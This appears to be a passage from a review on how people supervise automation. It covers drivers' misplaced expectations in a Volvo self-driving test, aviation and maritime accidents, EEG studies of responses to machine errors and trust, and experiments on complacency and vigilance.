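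A Volvo experiment examined driver surprise in cars that steer, brake and accelerate for themselves but need a driver to supervise them. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat behind the wheel on a Swedish test track while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary inflatable car or full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The obstacle had been briefly visible on a curve more than ten seconds earlier.

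In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told only to supervise a car designed to drive itself for the whole trip, and they received no reminders to watch the road. All of them looked away for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 looked away for more than eight. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, and a warning appeared if drivers looked away for too long. The 16 drivers in the second experiment first read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise. Halfway through their drive, the car also drifted into the next lane, and six of them did not intervene. The 60 drivers in the third experiment had half an hour of training, with videos and an explanation that the car would not detect some objects in the road. Half of them also had to keep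 their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Car | 15 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. Only some of the 21 had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel, though people sometimes describe all of them that way. Nine were in the groups that had to hold the wheel, and seven of those nine were holding it 15 seconds before the crash.

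Many drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act," one explained. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Of the 46 drivers who said they had high trust in the car to do so, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in the middle did.

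A reminder to look up may help an inattentive driver who does not see the obstacle, but a driver with the wrong expectation sees it and waits for the car to act. The timing of the drivers' reactions supports this distinction. Pipkorn and colleagues looked on video for the first sign that each driver had noticed something unexpected, such as a change of expression. In both the high-trust and low-trust groups, this sign appeared about 7.5 seconds before the car reached the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds.

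Inattention may still have contributed to the crashes. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the half-hour drive. Within the high-trust group, those who crashed tended to react later than those who did not, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Several drivers said they had not noticed the obstacle before the vehicle in front swerved, although they had been looking at it when it first became visible.

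The experiment has other limits. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a bag may have said they trusted the car to explain why they had done nothing. The drivers also knew they were in a test, and some assumed hitting the obstacle would be harmless. Nobody drove the same route manually, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 21 would have crashed without automation.

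### What eyes and hands can tell a regulator

When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote, European rules required a car with steering assistance to warn its driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to add a sound after 30. Most US states had no specific ban on driving hands-free. The Volvo results suggest that such rules are useful but incomplete. In the second experiment, no driver looked away for more than eight seconds once the car gave attention reminders. But in the third, 30% of drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 23% of those who didn't have to, and holding the wheel did not make drivers steer sooner.

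The difference in crashes was not statistically significant, but with only 30 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a considerable benefit. Holding the wheel may also help more in other emergencies. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers coped better with a car drifting out of its lane when the system required them to hold the wheel if they ignored its visual reminders. Still, a camera and a steering sensor can only detect whether a driver is looking and ready to steer, not whether the driver is waiting for the car to brake.

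US regulators have found the same kind of mismatch on public roads. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it found a critical safety gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In January 2025, the agency upgraded its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain roads, after finding that the system had limited ability to detect stationary vehicles in some conditions. A driver who has watched such a system brake smoothly for moving traffic has little reason to suspect this limitation. A system's name can add to the problem. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the term "Autopilot" was misleading.

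Drivers are also surprised when a car acts without need, and this can lead them to use its automation less. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems about why they switched them off. Their reasons included sudden braking for no apparent reason, jerky steering and unwanted lane changes. Some stopped using the system for a while after such braking. Users also described switching it off because they expected it to fail, which can be appropriate, as when a driver takes over before a junction that the car handles badly. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities, so they probably knew the system's weaknesses better than most drivers.

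### When designers are wrong about people

Designers' expectations of operators can be just as wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

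According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem, counter it immediately with their controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Boeing had tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement.

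In the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. The pilots had to interpret all of this while the nose kept going down, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might produce, and how those alerts would affect pilots, when they assess a design's safety.

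Two decades earlier, Woods and Sarter had recorded that some designers, when shown evidence that crews and automation were working badly together, said the system had "performed as designed" and blamed erratic human behaviour. But when a design depends on a person's response, its designers are predicting that response. If most trained pilots respond differently, the prediction was wrong, even if every component worked.

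### What an accident report can show about beliefs

Flight recorders show which controls the pilots moved, what the aircraft did and what the crew said, but not what the crew believed. Sarter and Woods write that the Bangalore pilot "must not have been aware" of being so close to the selected altitude. This is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a pilot who knew would probably have acted differently. At Cali, the crew's recorded questions show that they were lost by the time they asked them, but not what the pilots were thinking when they selected the beacon a few minutes earlier.

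Survivors can describe what they believed at the time, but only after learning what happened, and they may be facing blame or a lawsuit. The Volvo drivers had nothing comparable at stake, but they too gave their explanations only after they had hit or avoided the obstacle.

Investigators also know the outcome, which creates a risk of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. Someone who knows that the aircraft turned towards Bogotá will look straight at the instrument that showed the turn, but the crew had many instruments to watch and no reason yet to single that one out. Woods and Sarter list typical comments from reviewers, such as "How could they have missed X, it was the critical piece of information?" *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) also discusses how knowing the outcome affects judgments about who made an error.

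Such judgments affect the statistics. Woods and Sarter note that accident analyses attribute about 70% to 75% of aviation mishaps partly to human performance. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people often blame an accident on unreliable individuals who undermined an otherwise working system. Investigators who stop there will count Cali as a pilot error and leave out the database that gave the letter R to a different beacon.

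Hindsight can make designers look careless too. After a crash, a confusing menu seems an obvious hazard, although thousands of crews may have used it safely. Accident reports rarely include those flights, so they can show that a mismatch contributed to a crash but not how often the same mismatch is harmless. Surveys such as de Boer and Hurts's help estimate how often mismatches occur. To learn what operators believe without the influence of hindsight, researchers have to ask them beforehand, as Sarter and Woods did when they asked pilots on the simulated runway how they would abandon the takeoff.

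## How does the brain respond to a machine's errors?

Asking people what they expect of a machine interrupts their work and can affect their answers, because reflecting on one's trust in an agent can change that trust (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018, *Learning From the Slips of Others*). Some researchers therefore look for signs of a violated expectation in the brain's electrical activity, which changes within about a third of a second of a machine's error, before the person has said or done anything about it.

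### How researchers find the signal

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single event is usually only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and other brain activity, blinks and muscle movements hide it. Researchers therefore mark when each event happens, such as the instant a machine shows its answer, and cut out a second or so of the recording around it. They remove blinks, discard segments that are still too noisy and set the voltage just before the event to zero. They then average the remaining segments to get an event-related potential. Activity unrelated to the event mostly cancels out because it is positive in some segments and negative in others, while the response remains because it comes at about the same moment each time.

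The noise left after averaging shrinks with the square root of the number of segments. Suppose the response is 5 microvolts and unrelated activity varies between segments with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts. In a single segment, the response is almost impossible to see. Averaging 40 segments reduces the noise to about 3.2 microvolts, and averaging 160 reduces it to about 1.6. Researchers therefore need dozens of errors from each person, which is one reason they use short, repetitive tasks.

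### Signals that follow an error

In the early 1990s, researchers found that when people press the wrong button in a fast task, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips 50 to 100 milliseconds later. This dip, called the error-related negativity (ERN), is followed by a rise called the error positivity (Pe). According to *Errare machinale est*, a review of how brain-machine interfaces use such signals, studies have linked the size of the Pe to the person's awareness of the error. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* traces the ERN to a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

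People who watch someone else make an error show counterparts of both signals, called the observational ERN (oERN) and observational Pe (oPe). These are smaller and may come later. *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency* reports that the oERN peaks 200 to 350 milliseconds after the observed action and the oPe peaks at 250 to 500 milliseconds.

One influential theory is that these signals reflect a gap between the outcome a person predicted and the actual one. Zubarev (2018) found supporting evidence in people's responses to their own wrong movements, to negative feedback and to wrong output from a brain-computer interface. The responses came from largely the same brain areas, which suggests that one system compares outcomes with predictions whether the error is the person's or the machine's. The theory is not settled, and Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) note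 in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that other researchers link the ERN to conflict between competing responses or to the control of attention and action.

If the theory is correct, a machine's error should produce a larger brain response in someone who was confident that the machine would be right. Researchers might then be able to use the response to measure how much a person expects of a machine without asking them.

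### Watching four algorithms

de Visser and colleagues tested this idea with 21 people, 19 of whom provided enough usable data. They used the flanker task, in which a person sees a row of arrows and presses a key to show which way the middle one points. The arrows on either side may point the other way, which causes mistakes. Participants did the task themselves in six blocks of 160 trials and watched algorithms do it in 12 more. While watching, they saw only the middle arrow, and one of two small circles lit up to show the algorithm's answer. Every 8 to 24 trials they had to report whether the last answer had been right, which kept them attentive. After each block they rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 9.

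Participants read that some of the world's top programmers had written two of the four algorithms and that low-grade programmers had written the other two. One algorithm in each pair was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. De Visser and colleagues predicted that errors by the reliable "expert" would produce the largest signals and errors by the unreliable "novice" the smallest.

Participants' own errors produced a clear ERN. The average voltage was −6.8 microvolts after errors and 3.2 after correct answers, a gap of 10. When an algorithm made the error, the gap was only 2 microvolts but statistically significant, so people responded to the algorithm's errors too. The size of this early signal did not differ significantly with the algorithm's reliability or the story about its programmers, and it was unrelated to trust ratings.

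The later signal, the oPe, did depend on reliability.

| Algorithm's answer | Share of that algorithm's answers | Average voltage (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% algorithm | 90% | 0.20 |
| Right, 60% algorithm | 60% | 1.23 |
| Wrong, 60% algorithm | 40% | 3.61 |
| Wrong, 90% algorithm | 10% | 6.29 |

The oPe was also larger where participants gave higher trust ratings. The expert and novice stories affected these ratings at first, but participants soon judged each algorithm by its performance. The stories had no significant effect on either brain signal, contrary to the prediction. De Visser and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for a reputation to matter, because anyone could see whether an answer was right.

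They see the oPe as a possible neural basis for automation surprise and the first-failure effect, since both involve an error that stands out from what a person expected. They also describe the oPe's link with the ratings as direct evidence that awareness of errors is critical to trust.

### Is the signal trust or surprise?

The four voltages in the table rise steadily as the answers become rarer. Correct answers fit the pattern too, with a slightly larger response when they came from the algorithm that gave them less often. Rarity alone could therefore explain the order, and de Visser and colleagues themselves attribute the larger oPe to the better algorithm's errors being less frequent. (The 90% algorithms' averages rested on about 43 errors per person and the 60% algorithms' on about 173, but a smaller number of errors makes an average less precise, not systematically larger.)

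Rarity makes it hard to use the oPe as a measure of trust, because rare events produce large brain responses even when trust has nothing to do with them. In a standard test called the oddball task, people watch a stream of stimuli for an occasional target. The target produces a large positive wave called the P300, which is larger when the target is rarer. This effect of rarity is compatible with the theory that these signals reflect a violated expectation, because people learn what to expect partly from how often it happens.

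The correlation with trust ratings does not resolve this, because people trust an algorithm more when it is right more often, and its errors are then also rarer. Trust and the oPe would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. The statistical model linking them controlled for the order in which participants saw the algorithms but not for the algorithms' reliability. A stronger test would compare people who watched equally reliable algorithms but trusted them to different degrees.

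Stites and colleagues ran such a comparison as part of a close follow-up with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Participants watched a simulated machine learning model identify the letters S and H, again with 60% or 90% of its answers right. The results differed from the earlier ones in several ways:

- The model's errors produced no detectable oERN.
- They did produce an oPe, but it was about the same size for both levels of reliability.
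- A later positive wave at the back of the head, 500 to 700 milliseconds after the answer, was larger for errors by the 90% model. Stites and colleagues think it resembles the P300.

They also looked for links between trust and brain signals within each of four blocks. Only one of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. In one of the 60% blocks, people with a smaller late wave reported more trust, the opposite of the pattern de Visser and colleagues had found for the oPe. If trust had no relation to any of the signals, 12 independent tests would produce at least one correlation this strong about one time in six. The lack of other significant correlations is also weak evidence against a link, because each block with the 90% model contained only 16 errors, too few for a precise average.

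Both experiments found that people respond to a machine's errors and that part of the response is larger when errors are rare, but they differed on which part. Stites and colleagues used letters where de Visser and colleagues had used arrows, which may have changed how participants processed the answers. They also chose their time windows after looking at the averaged recordings, a common practice that makes it easier to find a difference somewhere. The oERN seems especially unreliable. *The Bodily Appearance of a Virtual Partner*, an experiment on interaction with virtual characters, found none in any condition.

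In two of the blocks, the model was better at one letter than the other. At 60% overall accuracy, for example, it might be right on 80% of S's and 40% of H's. Stites and colleagues told half the participants which letter it handled better. This had no detectable effect on their brain responses or trust ratings, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Watching the machine seems to have mattered more than reading about it, as with the stories about expert and novice programmers.

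Separating the brain's response to errors from its response to rare events requires an experiment in which errors are common. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, cite work by Pezzetta and colleagues in which observed errors produced an oERN even when they were frequent. But rarity alone could still explain the difference between a 60% and a 90% algorithm. In *Slip or fallacy?*, where people watched videos of others playing the piano, how often each kind of event occurred explained the responses as well as whether the notes were wrong did.

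Participants in the experiment by de Visser and colleagues only watched and never had to decide whether to take an algorithm's advice, which the researchers acknowledge as another limit. So nobody knows whether those with a larger oPe would have relied on the algorithm more, or relied on it less after seeing it fail. Even a perfect measure of trust might not have predicted this, because how much people trust automation can differ from how much they use it. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) therefore recommend directly studying the decision to use automation.

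### A person's errors and a machine's

In *Human or not human?* (Somon et al., 2019), participants supervised either a human or an automated system in a version of the flanker task. The brain's response to both human and system errors was a dip followed by a P300-like rise over the front and centre of the scalp, but the rise was significantly smaller for the system's errors. The perfect automation schema suggests the opposite, because if people thought of machines as infallible, a machine's error should surprise them more than a person's and produce a larger response.

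This result counts against the schema only if the size of the rise depends on surprise alone, and it probably doesn't. Participants may care more about a person's mistakes or pay more attention to a person. Somon and colleagues also found smaller responses to both kinds of error when the task was hard, presumably because the errors were harder to spot and participants were less sure they had happened. A weak signal could therefore mean that someone expected the error, didn't care about it or didn't notice it, and these possibilities have very different consequences when that person is supervising automation.

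*The absent P3a* (2025) compares trust and brain activity more directly. Participants monitored either a virtual human or an autonomous system as it classified real-world images, and the researchers varied how often the partner was wrong. Trust depended on the error rate and did not differ between the human and the system. However, the P300 response to errors spread across the scalp for the human partner but appeared only towards the back for the system. The response to the system lacked the P3a, a wave over the front and centre of the head that researchers associate with attention shifting to something unexpected. The same signal therefore cannot indicate the same level of trust in both cases. The researchers had not predicted the missing P3a, so the finding needs confirmation.

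Whether a person cooperates or competes with the machine may matter less. In *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, Perez-Osorio, Steindel and colleagues had people either collect points with an algorithm or compete against it. Their brains responded to the algorithm's errors in both cases, although those who competed did the task faster and made fewer errors themselves.

### When nobody shows the right answer

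In all these flanker tasks, an attentive observer can see that the machine is wrong, but users of real automation often know only that it did something they would not have done. Bertheau and Herrmann studied this situation in *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, in which 33 people watched a simulated self-driving car turn left through oncoming traffic. When the car's behaviour conflicted with their judgment of whether it should turn, their EEG showed a larger N2, a dip about 250 to 430 milliseconds after the event. The later P300 did not change.

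In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, a preprint that eLife published with its reviewers' reports, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) asked 34 participants to judge whether each of 560 faces was real or generated by AI. After each judgment, an icon showed what an AI had supposedly decided about the same face. Participants never learned the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI judged the faces independently, but a program generated its answers to disagree with theirs on a random 25% of trials. After every block of 28 faces, participants rated the AI's reliability from 0% to 100%.

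Disagreement produced an N2 about 290 milliseconds after the AI's answer appeared, then a P300 that peaked about 3 microvolts higher than after agreement. A machine can therefore trigger this sequence without making a known error. The AI agreed three times as often as it disagreed, so rarity may explain some of the effect, as in the flanker experiments.

More surprisingly, brain activity earlier in each trial, while participants were still looking at the face and hadn't yet seen the AI's answer, varied with how much their reliability rating changed at the end of the block. The researchers illustrated this with one electrode at one moment, about 220 milliseconds before the participant pressed a key. A stronger signal there was associated with a rising rating in 25 people and a falling rating in nine.

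The AI disagreed on seven faces in every block, so changes in its behaviour cannot explain why the ratings changed. Roeder and colleagues suggest that participants drew on confidence in their own judgments. Someone who felt sure about most faces in a block might have rated the AI more highly because it mostly agreed with them. This is plausible, but participants never rated their own confidence, and changes in alertness between blocks could also have affected both the recordings and the ratings.

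The reviewers doubted that the experiment measured trust. Participants were right on only about 50% of the faces, no better than guessing, and one reviewer questioned how hard they had tried. Because the AI's answers depended on theirs, its disagreements carried no information about the faces. The experiment also had no comparison with a partner that was not an AI, so the brain responses might follow any uncertain feedback. Roeder and colleagues replied that these faces had also fooled people in earlier research and that interviews after the experiment suggested participants had taken the task seriously. They added that they had tentatively expected the reliability ratings to relate to the P300 after the AI's answer, not to earlier activity. The link with earlier activity is therefore an exploratory finding that another experiment needs to repeat.

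### Measuring attention before anything goes wrong

Error signals are hard to use for measuring what people expect from good automation, because good automation rarely errs. A researcher would need about 4,000 trials to collect 40 errors from an aid that is right 99% of the time. Researchers can measure attention on every trial, including those where the aid is right.

Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) used two such measures in *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*. One was the N2pc, a signal that grows with the attention a person gives to a target in a visual search. Participants either searched for a line and reported its orientation themselves, or chose whether to confirm or overrule an algorithm's answer. Their N2pc was largest when they worked alone. It was smaller with a highly reliable algorithm than with an unreliable one, which suggests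 that they left more of the search to the better algorithm. *Measuring trust in Artificial Intelligence with the N2pc component* also reports a smaller signal with a more competent AI.

The second measure, contralateral delay activity (CDA), reflects how many items a person holds in memory from one side of a display compared with the other. Participants memorised one side while the algorithm was responsible for the other. Their CDA was less lopsided than when they worked alone and had only one side to watch, especially when the algorithm was unreliable, so they seem to have been memorising some of the algorithm's items too.

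Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese call both signals markers of trust, but they are arguably closer to markers of reliance, since they show how much of the work a person has handed over. They are useful for studying inattentive supervision, although a person may also pay less attention because of tiredness or boredom. Full attention also does not guarantee a correct expectation, as shown by the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it.

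### Machines that read error signals

Some engineers want to use these signals to correct a machine while it works. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person watched a robot reach for one of two targets. A program analysed the person's EEG, and if it detected an error response, the robot switched to the other target mid-reach. Other researchers aim to track a person's trust in the machine. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (2025), participants supervised a simulated robotic arm stowing equipment on the International Space Station while researchers searched their EEG for changes in trust.

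A robot that changes course in the middle of a reach has to act on a single noisy brain response, because it can't wait to average the responses to 40 errors. Programs that classify single responses make many mistakes. In an experiment where 11 people shared a steering task with a machine, a program identified whether a response followed the person's own error or the machine's with an average accuracy of 73%. Distinguishing errors from correct actions is a different problem, and accuracy varies with the task and the person, but the figure gives an idea of how much information a single response contains.

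Suppose a program detects 75% of a robot's errors and wrongly reports an error after 25% of the robot's correct actions. The robot chooses between two targets and switches whenever the program reports an error. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 choices.

| Robot's reliability | Errors at first | Errors corrected | Correct choices spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 300 | 150 | 250 |
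| 75% | 250 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 250 |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 225 | 250 |

The program would reduce accuracy if the robot were already reliable, though it would help a poor one. Its designers could require stronger evidence before it reported an error, but this would help little unless the program also got better at telling errors from correct choices. If it wrongly reported an error after only 1.4% of correct choices, it would detect only 20% of the errors, and the 90% reliable robot would make about 93 errors instead of 100. The brain's larger response to rare errors might make a reliable robot's mistakes somewhat easier to detect. If not, it would be safer for the robot to pause and ask when the program reports an error, although with the original program three out of four of the 90% reliable robot's pauses would be unnecessary.

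## Why do operators miss the failures of automation that usually works?

Operators who supervise dependable automation often miss its few failures or notice them late. This is usually called complacency. Definitions differ, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* they generally involve a person who monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. This definition describes only what people do and, unlike the everyday word, doesn't suggest smugness or neglect.

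The standard is the hardest part to apply because most accident reports, and many experiments, record that someone missed a failure but don't establish how often that person should have checked.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island while carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

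The cable to the ship's satellite-positioning antenna had failed soon after departure. The navigation system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind and current. The autopilot steered by this estimate for about 34 hours. The error grew to 17 miles over that time, an average of half a mile an hour, so the officers would not have seen a sudden jump.

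The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the system that had failed. Comparing it with the position from the separate radio-navigation receiver on the bridge would have exposed the error. How often people check is therefore only part of the standard, because a check is useful only if it can reveal the failure.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also faulted the company for not ensuring that officers were adequately trained on the system.

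### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people monitor badly. Forty people took part in two experiments, using a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to keep a drifting marker on target by hand, manage the fuel supply, and supervise an automatic routine that detected engine malfunctions, all at the same time. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

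Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the routine always caught 14 of them (87.5%), and for others it always caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were doing much worse than those whose routine varied in reliability. They caught 33% of the routine's failures, compared with 82% for the other group, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants who monitored the engine by hand caught over 70% of malfunctions. So people helped by a routine with constant reliability caught a smaller share of the malfunctions left to them than people with no help.

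The 33% includes participants whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every 16. They may have left the engine to the routine because they did not know how poor it was. Someone who notices every success and a third of the failures sees nine successes and about two failures in ten minutes, which makes the routine look about 80% reliable. The less people monitor the automation, the better it seems, which gives them less reason to monitor it. A routine whose reliability changes every ten minutes may interrupt this cycle, since a run of failures is harder to overlook.

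When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

### An earlier experiment that found little effect

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, expected to find complacency but mostly did not. For *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, they asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, each with a label giving its altitude and speed. Students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and any label in which three Xs had replaced the altitude.

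Half the students had an aid that alerted them when two aircraft were at the same altitude. It flagged 22 of the 24 cases, missing one in the first half-hour and another near the end. The researchers had told these students that the aid would miss a few cases and that catching those was an important part of the job. Students had 90 seconds to find each one. The other half did the same task without an aid.

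| Case the aid missed | Found with aid | Found without aid | Average time with aid | Average time without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Near the end | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

The students with the aid found 35 of the 40 cases it missed, and the others found 36. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted a larger difference at the end of the session, after people had had time to become dependent on the aid. But the aided students were significantly slower only on the first case.

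However, they took twice as long to find it, and most definitions of complacency count delay as a failure of monitoring. A few very slow students account for much of the difference, so the aid seems to have affected some people a great deal and others hardly at all. Students in both groups spotted the three Xs equally quickly, so the slow ones were probably still looking at the labels but may have stopped comparing the altitudes on them.

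Thackray and Touchstone suggest that students who saw themselves as the aid's backup were motivated to stay alert. The two groups' similar ratings of effort and attentiveness fit this explanation. Another reason may be that the students had no separate manual task to attend to. That would fit the nearly perfect detection that Parasuraman and colleagues found when monitoring was people's only task.

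### Busy elsewhere or barely awake?

Taking away the other two tasks almost eliminated the misses, which suggests that operators miss failures mainly because they give their attention to other work. If idleness were the cause, removing those tasks should have made detection worse.

Eye-movement studies also show that people who miss automation failures look less often at the part of the screen that would reveal them, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so the position of the gauges does not fully explain it. The same pattern appeared in an air accident in which the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, absorbed by an indicator light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

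An experiment by de Waard and colleagues (1999) is harder for this account to explain. Twenty people drove a simulated car on an automated highway, where the car controlled its own speed, including in a close line of vehicles. When the automation failed and the car came uncomfortably close to the vehicle ahead, only half the drivers took over, although none of them had another task. Automated driving had also reduced the drivers' mental effort and physiological activation.

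The result could mean that underworked people become inattentive. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that attentional capacity shrinks when there is little to do, leaving operators with less to draw on when something goes wrong. But some drivers may have seen the gap closing and waited for the car to brake, as many did in the Volvo experiment. They rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the study, which suggests they recognised the danger, at least afterwards. The figure of one half is also imprecise, because with 20 drivers the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

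People's minds may also wander when automation frees up their time. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots thought more about unrelated matters when the automation did more and they did not interact with it. In the studies they review, people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time, depending on the task and the method. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacent operators give their spare attention to unrelated thoughts, but add that distraction could instead lead pilots to depend on the automation.

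These explanations are compatible, and which matters more probably depends on the job. A pilot preparing to land has plenty of other work, while someone supervising a motorway drive for three hours has almost none. We can learn little about the third hour of such a drive from 30-minute laboratory sessions.

Ordinary learning could be enough to produce complacency, so it need not begin with an attitude towards the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic effect and the benefits of changing reliability and of giving control back to the operator from time to time. This does not prove that people learn in the same way.

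### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied how operators respond to a single automation failure. Operators who had seen the automation work perfectly for some time responded poorly when it failed. Studies of trust have found the same first-failure effect.

Signal detection theory explains part of the difficulty. Suppose an operator glances at a noisy gauge and has to decide whether it shows a failure. Her d′ is 3, which means she reads the gauge well. If half the cases are failures and misses and false alarms are equally bad, her best criterion is 0 and she catches 93% of failures. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure, most faint signs of failure are false alarms, so her best criterion rises to 2.3 and she catches 21%.

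If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator's best criterion is only about 0.8, and she catches 77% of failures. This example covers only the times she looks, and operators who expect failures to be rare also look less often.

Tiredness also makes operators worse at monitoring, with or without automation. In the radar experiment, students without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to find two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It differs from complacency because a person can try to monitor as often as the standard requires and still become slower at it.

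Most laboratory automation fails far more often than the systems operators supervise at work. The better routine used by Parasuraman and colleagues missed 12 malfunctions an hour. Gouraud and colleagues cite systems that fail once in ten million hours, or about 125 working lifetimes of 80,000 hours each. Researchers use high failure rates because they need enough failures to measure. They can calculate a detection rate for a participant who faces 24 failures, whereas a single failure shows only whether the participant noticed it. After the first failure, however, they are testing someone who has already learned that the machine can fail.

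Laboratory results may therefore understate the problem for very reliable systems. They could also overstate it, because professionals have training, colleagues and alarms that student volunteers lack. Detection rates such as 33% show which conditions make monitoring worse, but an airline cannot use them to predict what share of failures its pilots will miss. The amount of the job that is automated also affects how well a person recovers after noticing a failure.

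Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible in theory. On this view, lapses in monitoring reflect the limits of human attention, and designers should not expect training or motivation to remove them.

The radar experiment supports a narrower claim, that over two hours the students became worse at finding conflicts they could see only by comparing labels. They never missed the three Xs, and they did not become significantly slower at spotting them. Making a failure obvious may therefore help even where asking people to concentrate does not.

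Some failures are hard to catch even when a person checks every case. The smartphone inspectors studied by Tan and colleagues did so, yet they were slow to report that their aid had become less reliable. The delay arose because they needed more cases to tell a worse aid from a run of bad luck, not because they were complacent.

### How often should an operator check?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator cannot watch several things at once, so even one who divides her time perfectly will miss some signals. They write that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor system design may be at fault (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator checked less often than was optimal.

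An optimal rate weighs the cost of checking against the harm a check might prevent. Suppose that an operator looks after a pump. Each check costs $1 of her time, and a failed pump costs $200 an hour until she notices it. If she checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. With a failure rate of λ per hour, her average cost per hour is approximately:

cost = 1/T + λ × 200 × T/2

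The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of failures. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2 ÷ 200λ).

| Pump fails once in | Best time between checks | Average delay in noticing | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
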